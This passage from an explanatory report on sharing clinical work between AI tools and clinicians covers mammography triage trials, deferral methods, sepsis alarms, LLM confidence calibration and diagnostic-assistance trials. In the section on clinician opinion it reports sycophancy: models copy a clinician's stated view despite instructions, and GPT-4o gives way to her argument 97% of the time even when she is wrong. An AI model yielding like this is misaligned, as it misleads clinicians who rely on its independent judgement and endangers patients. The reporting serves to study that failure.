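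In the low group, two readers would find 7.04 of the eight cancers and one reader would find 6.4, a loss of about 0.6. In the high group, two readers would find 45.8 of the 52 cancers without the tool's marks. If the marks raise their detection rate from 88% to 94%, they would find 48.9, a gain of about 3.1. Overall, the programme would find about 2.5 more cancers with 45% fewer readings. Without the marks, it would save the same number of readings but find about 0.6 fewer cancers than before.

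The programme can also raise or lower the score at which a scan gets two readings. The middle row of the table is the example above. The other two rows assume that raising the score leaves 14 cancers in the low-score group and lowering it leaves four. The marks appear only on high-score scans.

| High-score scans | Total readings | Cancers in low group | Detections lost in low group | Detections gained in high group | Net gain |
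|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10,500 | 14 | 1.12 | 2.76 | 1.64 |
| 1,000 | 11,000 | 8 | 0.64 | 3.12 | 2.48 |
| 2,000 | 12,000 | 4 | 0.32 | 3.36 | 3.04 |

Raising the number of high-score scans from 500 to 1,000 adds 500 readings and finds 0.84 more cancers. Raising it to 2,000 adds another 1,000 readings but finds only 0.56 more. Each cancer in the low-score group reduces the expected number of detections by 0.14, of which 0.08 is because the scan has no second reader and 0.06 is because it has no marks. If 26 or more of the 60 cancers had low scores, the programme would find fewer cancers than with ordinary double reading.

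These figures probably overstate how well sorting works. Cancers with low scores are likely to be faint, so a single radiologist may well find fewer than 80% of them, especially if the low scores have made her less watchful.

In MASAI, very few of the known cancers had low scores. Among the first 40,000 women in the group with the tool, Lång and colleagues counted 208 cancers in the 2,875 scans that scored 10, 30 in the 6,351 that scored 8 or 9, and six in the 30,464 that scored 1 to 7. At the invented rates of 80% and 88%, a second reading of the 8s and 9s would find about three more cancers, or one for every 2,100 readings. A second reading of the scans that scored 1 to 7 would find one for every 51,000. A programme with radiologists to spare might double-read the 8s and 9s but would have little reason to double-read scans with lower scores.

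A software update can change this calculation even if the threshold stays at 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared an older and a newer version of one commercial tool. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the figure stayed at about 45%. The update would therefore have moved more cancers into the double-reading group, but radiologists were already finding those cancers.

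### PRAIM, where radiologists chose

The German PRAIM study covered 461,818 women, 12 screening sites, 119 radiologists and five makes of X-ray machine, so it is much closer to everyday practice than MASAI. Two radiologists read every scan, and each chose, scan by scan, whether to use software from Vara, a Berlin company that employed some of the study's authors. The software tagged scans with very low scores as "normal". If a radiologist cleared a scan with a very high score, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

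This alert, the "safety net", appeared on 2,233 scans. Radiologists changed their assessment of 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have caught some.

When at least one radiologist used the software, the adjusted detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 when neither did, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it.

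The comparison depends heavily on the adjustment. In the raw figures, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and radiologists recalled more women with the software than without it (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4). The worklist showed the "normal" tag before the radiologist chose a viewer. Some radiologists read the scans tagged normal in Vara's viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first could not zoom in on all four images together. This left a higher share of the cancers in the group without AI.

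The researchers learned of this habit while collecting data and had to replace their original analysis. For each scan, they estimated how likely its radiologists were to use the software, given the tag. They gave the most weight to scans for which the radiologists were about as likely to use it as not. This corrects for the tag and for differences between pairs of radiologists, but not for other, unrecorded reasons for choosing one viewer over the other. To look for leftover bias, they repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the tool. The difference was only 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so this check could have missed a fairly large bias.

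PRAIM therefore can't establish that the software caused the increase as firmly as a randomised trial could. It also can't show how much work the software saves, because two radiologists still read every scan. Eisemann and colleagues did not yet have figures for interval cancers. Overdiagnosis is a bigger worry in PRAIM than in MASAI, because in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women and accounted for more than half of the additional cancers, compared with 23 of the 76 in MASAI.

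### Deferral and the CoDoC method

In both MASAI and PRAIM, at least one radiologist read every scan. Under deferral, the tool would assess some scans alone and pass the rest to clinicians. CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) is a method for deciding which cases to pass on. Researchers at Google and elsewhere published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. An earlier version of the paper, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), also describes the method.

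CoDoC learns from past cases for which the hospital has the tool's score, the clinicians' verdict and the true answer, such as a biopsy result. For every possible score, it estimates whether the tool or the clinicians are more likely to be right. Suppose that on scans with scores near 0.02, the tool is right 99% of the time and the radiologists 97%. CoDoC would use the tool's answer for those scans. If the tool is right 60% of the time on scans with scores near 0.4 and the radiologists 80%, CoDoC would send those scans to the radiologists, who would read them without the tool.

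Because few patients have the disease, the estimates for any narrow band of scores fluctuate by chance, so CoDoC smooths them across neighbouring scores before comparing them. As with any cut-off, someone also has to weigh missed disease against false alarms. CoDoC needs only the score, so a hospital can use it with a commercial tool it can't alter.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past scans from 25,856 British women. Compared with double reading, it kept the same cancer detection rate and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. They also report 25% fewer false positives, although the specificities they give, 96.1% for double reading and 96.9% for CoDoC, imply a reduction of about 20%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives for three of five commercial tools. For the other two, no deferral rule based on the score could have made a significant difference. So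 a hospital can't assume that its tool's scores will show when to trust the tool.

All these results come from past readings, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the settings as "hypothetical". The radiologists in the data had read an ordinary mix of scans, not just the ones a tool would pass to them.

Eisemann and colleagues did a similar calculation on more recent patients in PRAIM, estimating what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged "normal". Radiologists would have done 56.7% fewer readings, and the adjusted detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software. But radiologists who used the software found 20 cancers among the scans tagged normal, and those women would have received the all-clear. Some eye-screening tools already report results without a doctor, but most of the research on deferral rules has not been put into practice.

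Later work has mostly refined the rule. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist for liver fibrosis staging* applied a similar idea to scarring of the liver. The model was better at recognising early scarring, and the radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage. Splitting the cases between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92% in test data. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) adds the option of passing a case to the clinician with advice from the tool. That could help with hard cases, but clinicians would again face the problem of weighing the tool's opinion against their own.

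A fixed rule also doesn't adjust for changes in clinicians' accuracy during the week. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) tests a rule that gives the model more of the chest X-rays when radiologists are tired. The rule adapted as intended, but the researchers simulated the tiredness and exaggerated it to make differences between methods visible.

### Alarms on the ward

Clinicians and tools can also share cases by score on a hospital ward, where a patient can get worse while no clinician is looking at her chart. Software can recalculate every patient's risk score whenever new measurements arrive and alert a clinician if the score crosses a threshold. The clinician then examines the patient. Hospitals use such alarms for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.

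An unnecessary second reading of a mammogram, however, takes a radiologist a minute at a time of her choosing, while an unnecessary alarm takes a nurse or doctor away from another patient. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* warns that interruptions, including AI alerts, break up physicians' work, encourage workarounds and lead to errors. Software that recalculates a score many times a day also has many chances to raise a false alarm.

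An alarm can perform badly even after hospitals have adopted it, as happened with a sepsis model from Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records. Sánchez reports that the model scored 0.63 in an independent check published in 2021, on the same scale where the Stanford X-ray tool scored 0.85. A score of 0.63 means that, given one random patient with sepsis and one without, the model rates the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time.

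To see what that means on a ward, suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis and that the scores of patients with and without it follow bell curves of the same width. If the hospital accepts false alarms for 20% of patients without sepsis, the alarm will catch about 18 of the 50 and go off for 190 others. About one alarm in 12 will be right, and clinicians will have to find the other 32 cases themselves.

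According to Sánchez, routine use of the model had not exposed the problem. A nurse can tell that an alarm is wrong for her patient, but she can't see how often the alarms are right across thousands of patients, so someone has to measure that.

TREWS, a sepsis alarm, had better results in a 2022 study at five American hospitals. Patients with sepsis were less likely to die if a clinician confirmed the alarm within three hours than if one confirmed it later or not at all. But as in PRAIM, clinicians' behaviour determined which group a patient was in. Clinicians may respond faster on well-staffed wards, or to patients whose sepsis is easier to recognise, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences they had recorded.

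Randomisation avoids this problem. In a Saudi Arabian trial published in 2024, hospital wards switched on an electronic sepsis alert in random order, and fewer patients died in hospital once the alert was on. The alert used a fixed rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness rather than a trained model, so the benefit came from getting clinicians to respond to signs that anyone could measure. A hospital considering a predictive alarm should therefore compare it with such a rule as well as with no alarm.

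## What changes when the tool is generative

Sorting and deferral depend on scores that can be compared across patients. A generative system responds in prose to whatever a clinician types, so it may not produce a score for ranking patients, and there may be no single question on which to test it.

### The two kinds of tool compared

| Property | Predictive tool | Generative system |
|---|---|---|
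| Range of questions | One, fixed in advance | Almost any, including ones nobody has tested |
| Form of output | A score, a label or a mark on an image | Free text, such as a list, a plan or a letter |
| Probability | Usually a score for each case, which the hospital can compare with outcomes | None by default; a number given on request is more generated text |
| Dependence on wording | Little or none, because the input has a fixed format | Often large |
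| Stability between runs | Normally the same output for the same input | The answer can differ each time |
| Stability between versions | Changes with updates | Changes with updates and with settings, such as how long the model reasons |
| How an error looks | A wrong number or a misplaced mark, without reasons | A fluent paragraph that reads like a correct one |
| Validation | Sensitivity and specificity on past cases with known answers | A separate test for each task, often with experts as graders |

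The lack of a trustworthy probability matters most for deferral. The tool in the Stanford X-ray experiment calculated a probability for each finding, whereas a language model calculates probabilities for the next fragment of text. According to *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, a model may present an answer confidently even when these probabilities are very uncertain. A predictive tool's score can also be poor, as the Epic sepsis model's was, but a hospital can find that out by comparing scores with outcomes.

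The clinician writes the input to a generative tool, so wording matters. In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, a test on written accounts of epilepsy, adding worked examples to the prompt raised the models' measured confidence by 13.75%, and adding a specialist's reasoning raised it by 21%. However, high confidence did not guarantee a correct answer.

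A generative tool's accuracy also depends on its settings. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) found that, on difficult published cases, GPT-5 listed the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of runs with its reasoning switched off and in up to 82.5% with more reasoning. A hospital that tests the tool at one setting therefore doesn't know how accurate it will be at another.

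Validation is also more work. Testing MYCIN took eight specialists, who graded its advice on ten cases of meningitis. A hospital would need a similar test for each task it gives a generative system, and probably again after a major update.

### Confidence scores and deferral

Deferral by threshold requires a score that tends to be higher when the tool is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 900 right and states 90% confidence every time. The model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. But no threshold can separate the 100 errors from the rest, so a clinic would have to accept every answer or none.

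*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of six models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from 20 specialties. Each model answered every question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 100. The researchers grouped the answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.3 for GPT-5 and 12.7 for GPT-4o. It also varied by subject, from 4.1 points on skin disease to 14.1 on social and preventive medicine. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but only fifth in calibration.

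A gap of 6 points is less impressive than it sounds, because these models got 85% to 91% of the questions right and one that gave its confidence as 90% every time would also have a small gap. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested thresholds directly. It used eight fairly small, freely downloadable models and gave them 1,206 brain MRI slices from patients treated for glioma, a brain tumour, and 2,682 from healthy volunteers. The models classified each slice by whether it showed a tumour or gross abnormality, and gave a confidence rating.

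The researchers then tried every possible threshold, using the correct answers to choose the best one. On the patients' slices, no threshold gave any model even a small set of answers with an error rate of 5% or less. With 10% errors allowed, Gemma-4-12B could keep 24.4% of the slices, and no other model could keep more than 2.5%.

This may be because Gemma's own confidence figures depended mostly on which answer it gave, rather than on whether that answer was correct. Across both groups, its average confidence was 96.9% when it correctly reported a tumour and 97.0% when it wrongly reported one. When it reported no tumour, the average was 90.5% whether it was right or wrong.

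InternVL2.5-8B missed 58% of the patients' slices with tumour or treatment-related change. Testing only on healthy volunteers would not have revealed this, because the model was wrong on only about 4% of their slices and could have met the 5% target without deferring any. Larger commercial models may do better, but a hospital would have to show that on its own patients.

Another way to get a confidence score is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often its answers agree. *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* cites an earlier study in which such counts scored 0.68 to 0.79 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing. That is useful but not strong. Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* that repeated answers can also agree because they share a mistake.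 Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared 27 ways of estimating confidence during a consultation in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*. They found that medical data worsened the weaknesses of methods based on agreement or word probabilities, and that a good estimate also has to reflect how much of the necessary information the model has collected.

A hospital could instead let the model choose when to hand a case over. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested this with 50 synthetic patients, each presented with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of their findings. GPT 5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 could each give a diagnosis, ask for one more finding or defer to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 situations, the three models did not all choose the same action. When the models had all the findings, Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases, while Qwen asked for another finding in 50%, though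 the prompt hadn't told it that none remained. How many cases reached a clinician would therefore depend heavily on which model the hospital bought, and the hospital would have no threshold to adjust.

Extra engineering helps language models handle diagnostic uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, the best off-the-shelf model scored 0.057 out of 1 at recognising such uncertainty, while models with further training on the task scored 0.594 to 0.658. In *MoBayes* (2026), a language model handles the conversation and a separate statistical module calculates the probability of each disease. A threshold can then be set on that probability, though the test covered only 50 cases.

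Even if a model scored well, clinicians could still make more mistakes when it abstains. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model.

### How a clinician's opinion changes the answer

Lopez and colleagues also tested what happens when a clinician shares her own view before asking for the model's. They took 61 case records that the New England Journal of Medicine published between January 2024 and January 2026 and cut each one off before the experts' discussion. They tested eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-80B and LLaMA-3.3-70B. Several ran at more than one reasoning setting, for a total of 21 variants.

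Each variant worked through every case 20 times under each of three conditions:

- **Case alone.** The model saw only the case.
- **Expert view.** The prompt added a differential diagnosis that included the correct answer, along with sensible next steps.
- **Flawed view.** The researchers deleted the correct diagnosis from that list and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced clinician might propose.

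Although instructed to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the expert clinician, the model still borrowed from her. When it was given only the case, its list included at least three of her diagnoses in 65.8% of runs, compared with 93.5% after it had seen her list. For next steps, the figure rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. GPT-4o also moved sharply towards views that clinicians had typed in during an earlier trial, so the effect did not depend on the researchers' tidy lists.

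The expert view made all 21 variants more likely to list the correct diagnosis, by 20.4 percentage points on average. The expert's list included that diagnosis, so some of the gain is copying, and the study can't separate copying from better reasoning. The flawed view made the variants less likely to list the correct diagnosis, by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of them. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, but there was none for Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting.

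The flawed list only left out the right diagnosis, but in a further experiment the clinician argued with the model after it had committed to a diagnosis. She made the case for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong, and for a plausible alternative if it was right. GPT-4o gave way 100% of the time when she was right and 97% of the time when she was wrong, so she could learn almost nothing from its agreement. GPT-5 with reasoning gave way about 27% of the time when she was right and 6% to 7% when she was wrong. Its agreement was therefore some evidence that she was right, but it also kept most of its own mistakes.

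The 20 repetitions also show how misleading a single reply can be. Clinicians had graded the bad next steps by potential harm. Averaged across the variants, the models repeated 41% of the severe ones in at least one run but only 9.7% in more than half of the runs. Keeping only the steps that recur in most runs would remove most of the harmful ones, but it would also discard about a fifth of the expert's helpful steps. Gemini 3 Pro's overlap with the harmful steps hardly rose after it had seen them, so it would have proposed most of the ones it repeated even without the clinician's input.

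Lopez and colleagues tried putting a sentence such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the clinician's view in prompts to three models, and this recovered the lost diagnoses in all three. The result is encouraging, but it again shows how much the models' answers depend on wording. The study used written cases and no clinician acted on the answers, so it measured changes in the models' output, not harm to patients.

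### Why the system is no longer a second reader

A generative system that has read the clinician's opinion no longer judges the case independently, even when its instructions say that it should.

In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the clinician and the tool could together get at most 920 right. Suppose the tool now reads her answer before giving its own. It adopts her view in 60 of the 70 cases where only she was right, and in 40 of the 170 where only the tool was right. The tool's score rises from 850 to 870, but both are now wrong on 120 scans instead of 80, so together they can get at most 880 right. A hospital that measured only the tool's accuracy would count this as an improvement.

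The software in the mammography trials could not make this error because it never received the radiologist's opinion. With a generative system, someone has to keep the clinician's opinion out of the input. Starting a new conversation may not be enough, since a pasted record often includes a referral diagnosis or a colleague's impression. Barone and colleagues note that asking the same model to think again doesn't provide an independent opinion.

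### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

A clinician can check a score of 0.3 only against the scan, but she can check the claims in an explanation against what she knows about the patient. If a system ranks a lung clot low for a woman with chest pain on the grounds that she has had no recent surgery, a clinician who took her history will remember her recent knee operation and see the mistake.

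Barone and colleagues warn that the same fluency can make a doubtful case look settled, even when the system had incomplete information. If the answer includes a suggestion the clinician made herself, she may find it especially convincing because it looks like someone else's reasoning.

In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what physicians look for in such reasoning. Six language models from 2025 and eight physicians worked on nine cases, questioning a simulated patient before giving a diagnosis and treatment principles. Each case had answers from all six models and three physicians (a senior specialist, a junior specialist and a doctor from another field). The researchers evened out the writing style, and 37 other physicians scored and ranked the answers.

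Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 ranked first most often, with senior specialists close behind and doctors from other fields last. The rankings depended most on whether an answer seemed acceptable and workable in practice. The logic of the questions put to the patient mattered at least as much as diagnostic accuracy, although physicians in the interviews had called accuracy decisive. The scores overlap too much to separate these influences cleanly, but a system that asks sensible questions may well earn more trust than its diagnosis deserves.

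The physicians also caught dangerous advice in well-organized answers. One model proposed large volumes of fluid for a patient with kidney injury after heart failure, whose heart could not have coped with them. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified a rare neurological disease but gave incoherent reasons for the diagnosis. However, the physicians had reference answers beside the ones they were judging, so the study can't show how often a clinician without a reference answer would accept a persuasive but wrong explanation.

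### Answers with citations

Some products for clinicians try to make answers checkable by basing them on the medical literature. The software searches a collection of papers and guidelines and passes the most relevant passages to the language model, which writes an answer that cites them. This process, called retrieval, suits the most common use in the American Medical Association's survey, which is summarizing research and standards of care.

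A clinician can use a citation to check whether the source exists, how old it is, which patients it covers and whether it contains the claim, but not whether the search missed a newer guideline or a trial with the opposite result. Barone and colleagues stress that a citation also doesn't establish that the source supports the conclusion the model drew from it. The clinician has to read the source to judge that, and doing so for every sentence may be impractical on a busy ward.

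An AI tool can also cite a guideline correctly and still give advice that is wrong for a particular patient. The 2026 guideline on lung clots recommends direct oral anticoagulants for patients who can take them, but it contains no information about a particular patient's kidney function or other drugs. Barone and colleagues describe a small simulation in which a model had the relevant guideline on antibiotics for surgery. Its advice still carried significant prescribing risks in two of 20 scenarios, including a failure to repeat a dose. They also cite an evaluation of Almanac, a system whose answers raters judged to be better when it searched a curated collection. Retrieval therefore seems to help, but the evaluation did not show that the answers suited individual patients.

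Retrieval doesn't remove the influence of the clinician's opinion either. If she asks how to treat pneumonia in a breathless patient, the search will probably return papers on pneumonia. Every citation may be accurate even if a blood clot is causing the breathlessness.

### Dividing cases and dividing tasks

Hospitals mostly assign cases to predictive tools, as in sorting mammograms, but they mostly use generative systems to do certain tasks for every patient, such as summarizing records or drafting discharge letters. A clinician remains responsible for each of those patients.

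Some tools don't fit this distinction. The software that marks growths during a colonoscopy is predictive, but it does the same task for every patient and doesn't sort them. A hybrid such as *MoBayes* converses like a generative system but produces a probability that could be used to divide cases.

Barone and colleagues describe a generative tool, built into a hospital's electronic records, that already helps decide which surgical patients need shared care from another medical team. In a 2026 study of 6,193 cases, its sensitivity was 94% and its specificity 74%, measured against the treating physicians' decisions. But those figures come from the 17% of cases on which physicians gave feedback, and the physicians could see the tool's recommendation at the time.

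## Deciding whether a generative system should propose diagnoses

A hospital can let a generative system draft letters and summarize records without letting it propose diagnoses. Proposing a diagnosis is a bigger step because it affects what the clinician asks, examines and tests next.

### The arguments on each side

The main argument for letting a generative system propose diagnoses is that clinicians miss them, often with serious consequences. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks et al., 2026) cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the United States. Clinicians can't test for a disease they haven't thought of, but a language model might suggest it, because it has learned from text about far more diseases than they will ever see.

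KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* describes a patient at a Boston hospital who had a blood clot in the lungs and got worse after first improving. The medical team suspected that the drug wasn't working. A model that later worked from the same records pointed instead to the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, and it was right.

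One argument against letting a generative system propose diagnoses is that a clinician may settle on the first one she sees and stop looking. Doctors call this premature closure, and the usual remedy is to write down several alternatives. A system that lists several diagnoses could therefore reduce the problem, or it could make it worse by putting a wrong one at the top.

The record a model receives is selective, because a clinician decided what to ask and write down. If nobody asks the woman with chest pain about the past month, her knee operation isn't in the record, and the model has less reason to suspect a clot. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, gave seven models the admission records of 158 patients with rare blood diseases, after removing any definitive diagnosis. The models tended to do better on patients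 whose admitting doctors had also come closer to the right diagnosis. The doctors' accuracy had a correlation of 0.57 with whether the models' ten suggestions included the right diagnosis, and 0.65 with how high the models ranked it.

This could be because some cases are easier for everyone. But a doctor who suspects the right disease also asks the right questions and records the answers. To the extent that this is the reason, a model helps least when the doctor suspects the wrong disease. It can still help sometimes, since the researchers also found records in which the doctor leaned toward the wrong diagnosis and the model gave the correct one.

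The third worry is needless testing. Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor about tiredness, and two of them have a certain rare disease. The system lists the disease for those two and for 98 others, and the doctor orders a blood test for all 100. The test will find the two patients, but if it is wrongly positive in 5% of people without the disease, it will also flag about five others, who may then need a biopsy. That may be worthwhile for a deadly disease with a good treatment, but a list of ten diagnoses can lead to ten such rounds of testing.

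### What models can do alone

The best-known recent evidence is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. The study included several experiments on teaching cases and one on the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. For each of these patients, OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced physicians each wrote a differential diagnosis from the record as it stood at three points: triage, the emergency physician's assessment, and admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them.

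The table shows how many of the 76 lists contained the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Point of care | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. The differences were statistically significant at the first two points but not at admission.

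The model and the physicians worked only from text and could not question or examine the patient, or look at a scan. This restriction limits a physician more than a language model, since a physician with an uncertain case would normally ask the patient more questions. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and point out that emergency decisions are often about urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient should go, rather than the exact diagnosis.

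The scoring has some weaknesses too. The two raters gave the same score only 54% of the time. When asked whether a human or a model had written each list, one rater said "can't tell" for 83.6% of them and guessed correctly for 15.2%. If both percentages are of all the lists, this rater was nearly always right when they guessed, so the blinding was good but not perfect. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objects that the researchers didn't analyse which patients the model got wrong. Its errors might be concentrated among older patients or people who don't speak English, for example.

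The model was also out of date by the time the study appeared in *Science*, nearly 17 months after OpenAI released o1. An earlier version of the study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), gives the release date as December 2024. Newer models would probably score higher overall, but not necessarily on every measure that matters. On 18 teaching cases, o1-preview typically listed 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly better than the older GPT-4 or the doctors, though so few cases could have revealed only a large improvement.

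Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which its developers described in the 2025 preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, addresses the worry about tests more directly. The software makes a language model play a panel of doctors, one of whom argues against the leading diagnosis and another of whom watches costs. It starts with a short summary of a difficult published case and must request each further finding or test, which adds to the bill. With OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model, it diagnosed about 80% of the cases correctly at an average cost of about $2,400. o3 alone was almost as accurate, but the average cost was about $7,850, so the panel mainly saved money on tests.

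The 21 physicians in the comparison diagnosed 20% of the cases correctly at a cost of nearly $3,000 per case, but they were not allowed to use search engines, reference works, colleagues or AI. Generalists rarely diagnose difficult published cases without looking anything up, so the gap between their 20% and the software's 80% is weak evidence of how either would do in a clinic. Every patient in the set also had a disease notable enough to publish, so the comparison couldn't measure how often the software would send a healthy person for tests. The model used, o3, has since been superseded.

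Models have done less well in other tests. epocrates' *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, despite strong final answers* (2026) summarizes a study of 21 models on standardized cases, in which they did fairly well at the final diagnosis but poorly at differential diagnosis and at handling uncertainty. o1's lists could still be good by Brodeur and colleagues' measure, since a list that contains the right answer may also include poor suggestions or omit dangerous conditions. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 clinical studies of language models. Models beat people in only a third of the direct comparisons, and less often when the tasks were realistic or the clinicians experienced.

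### What happens when doctors get the suggestions

A hospital that keeps its doctors needs to know how well they diagnose with the system's help. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the first widely cited trial, run in late 2023. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their ordinary reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The cases had never been published, so GPT-4 was unlikely to have memorized them.

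In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 doctors, mostly French kidney specialists, worked on up to ten difficult kidney cases. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answer.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) studied something closer to an ordinary appointment. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with a language model that played the patient. In a randomly chosen subset, an AI assistant listened and displayed a changing list of diagnoses, along with questions to ask and examinations to do. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

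Two news items from September 2026, MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* and Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy*, report on the ALLIANCE trial of Prof. Valmed, a language-model product that European rules allow its maker to sell for medical use. Both draw on a preprint by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues that has not yet been peer reviewed. In the trial, 82 physicians in Germany and Norway diagnosed three patients described in published reports. The comparison group could use any resource except language models, according to the trial's registration, which Syfrah reproduces.

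The table includes these trials, the second part of the study of rare blood diseases, and a meta-analysis, which pools results from many studies. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) first pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) describes an updated version of that preprint, which covers 42 studies up to June 2026.

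| Study | Cases and measure | Aids without the system | Doctors without it | Doctors with it | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Six general cases, points for reasoning | Ordinary references | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| ALLIANCE (MedPage Today) | Three rheumatology cases, first choice correct | Anything except language models | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Ten kidney cases, correct diagnosis among three | None | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
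| Cusacovich and colleagues | Forty simulated patients, correct diagnosis among three | None | 62.3% | 74.6% | – |
| Yu, Chen and colleagues | Rare blood diseases, five cases per doctor | – | Own first answer | Better for less experienced doctors, no significant gain for specialists | 70.3% (correct diagnosis among ten, all 158 records) |
| Tretow and colleagues, 2026 update | 42 pooled studies | – | – | Better by *g* = 0.22 | – |

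In the two trials with large gains, doctors without the system had nothing else to consult, while in the two without a gain they could look things up. The trials also differ in other ways, and this pattern isn't a firm rule. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, mainly about whether the doctor or the AI should go first, found gains over ordinary references. Still, most hospital doctors can look things up, so the hospital should expect a smaller gain than the kidney trial suggests.

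In ALLIANCE, doctors using Prof. Valmed did save time, taking 94 seconds per case compared with 206 seconds for those using other resources. But on the trial's three cases, the system alone put the right diagnosis first only 33.3% of the time, so doctors using it had little to gain. This doesn't fit Yesil Science's account of the trial as a case of a capable model whose ability doesn't carry over to its users. The confidence of doctors using the system rose to 57%, while their accuracy rose to 33%. Doctors without the system were just as clearly overconfident, so the software may not be the cause.

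The kidney trial does show that doctors often failed to use good advice. In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Doctors corrected only 85 of these, so *a* was about 0.48 in the notation of the earlier example with 1,000 scans. The gain within the AI group, from 25.4% to 57.5%, also looks larger than it was, because these doctors did worse before seeing any suggestion than the comparison group's 37.2%. Chance or the larger share of trainees could explain that, or doctors may try less hard when they know help is coming. The 20-point difference between the groups is a safer measure of the gain.

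Bentegeac and colleagues report that only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 appear to include every initially correct answer in the AI group, even those where GPT-5 was also right. If so, wrong suggestions misled initially correct doctors at a higher rate than one in 69.

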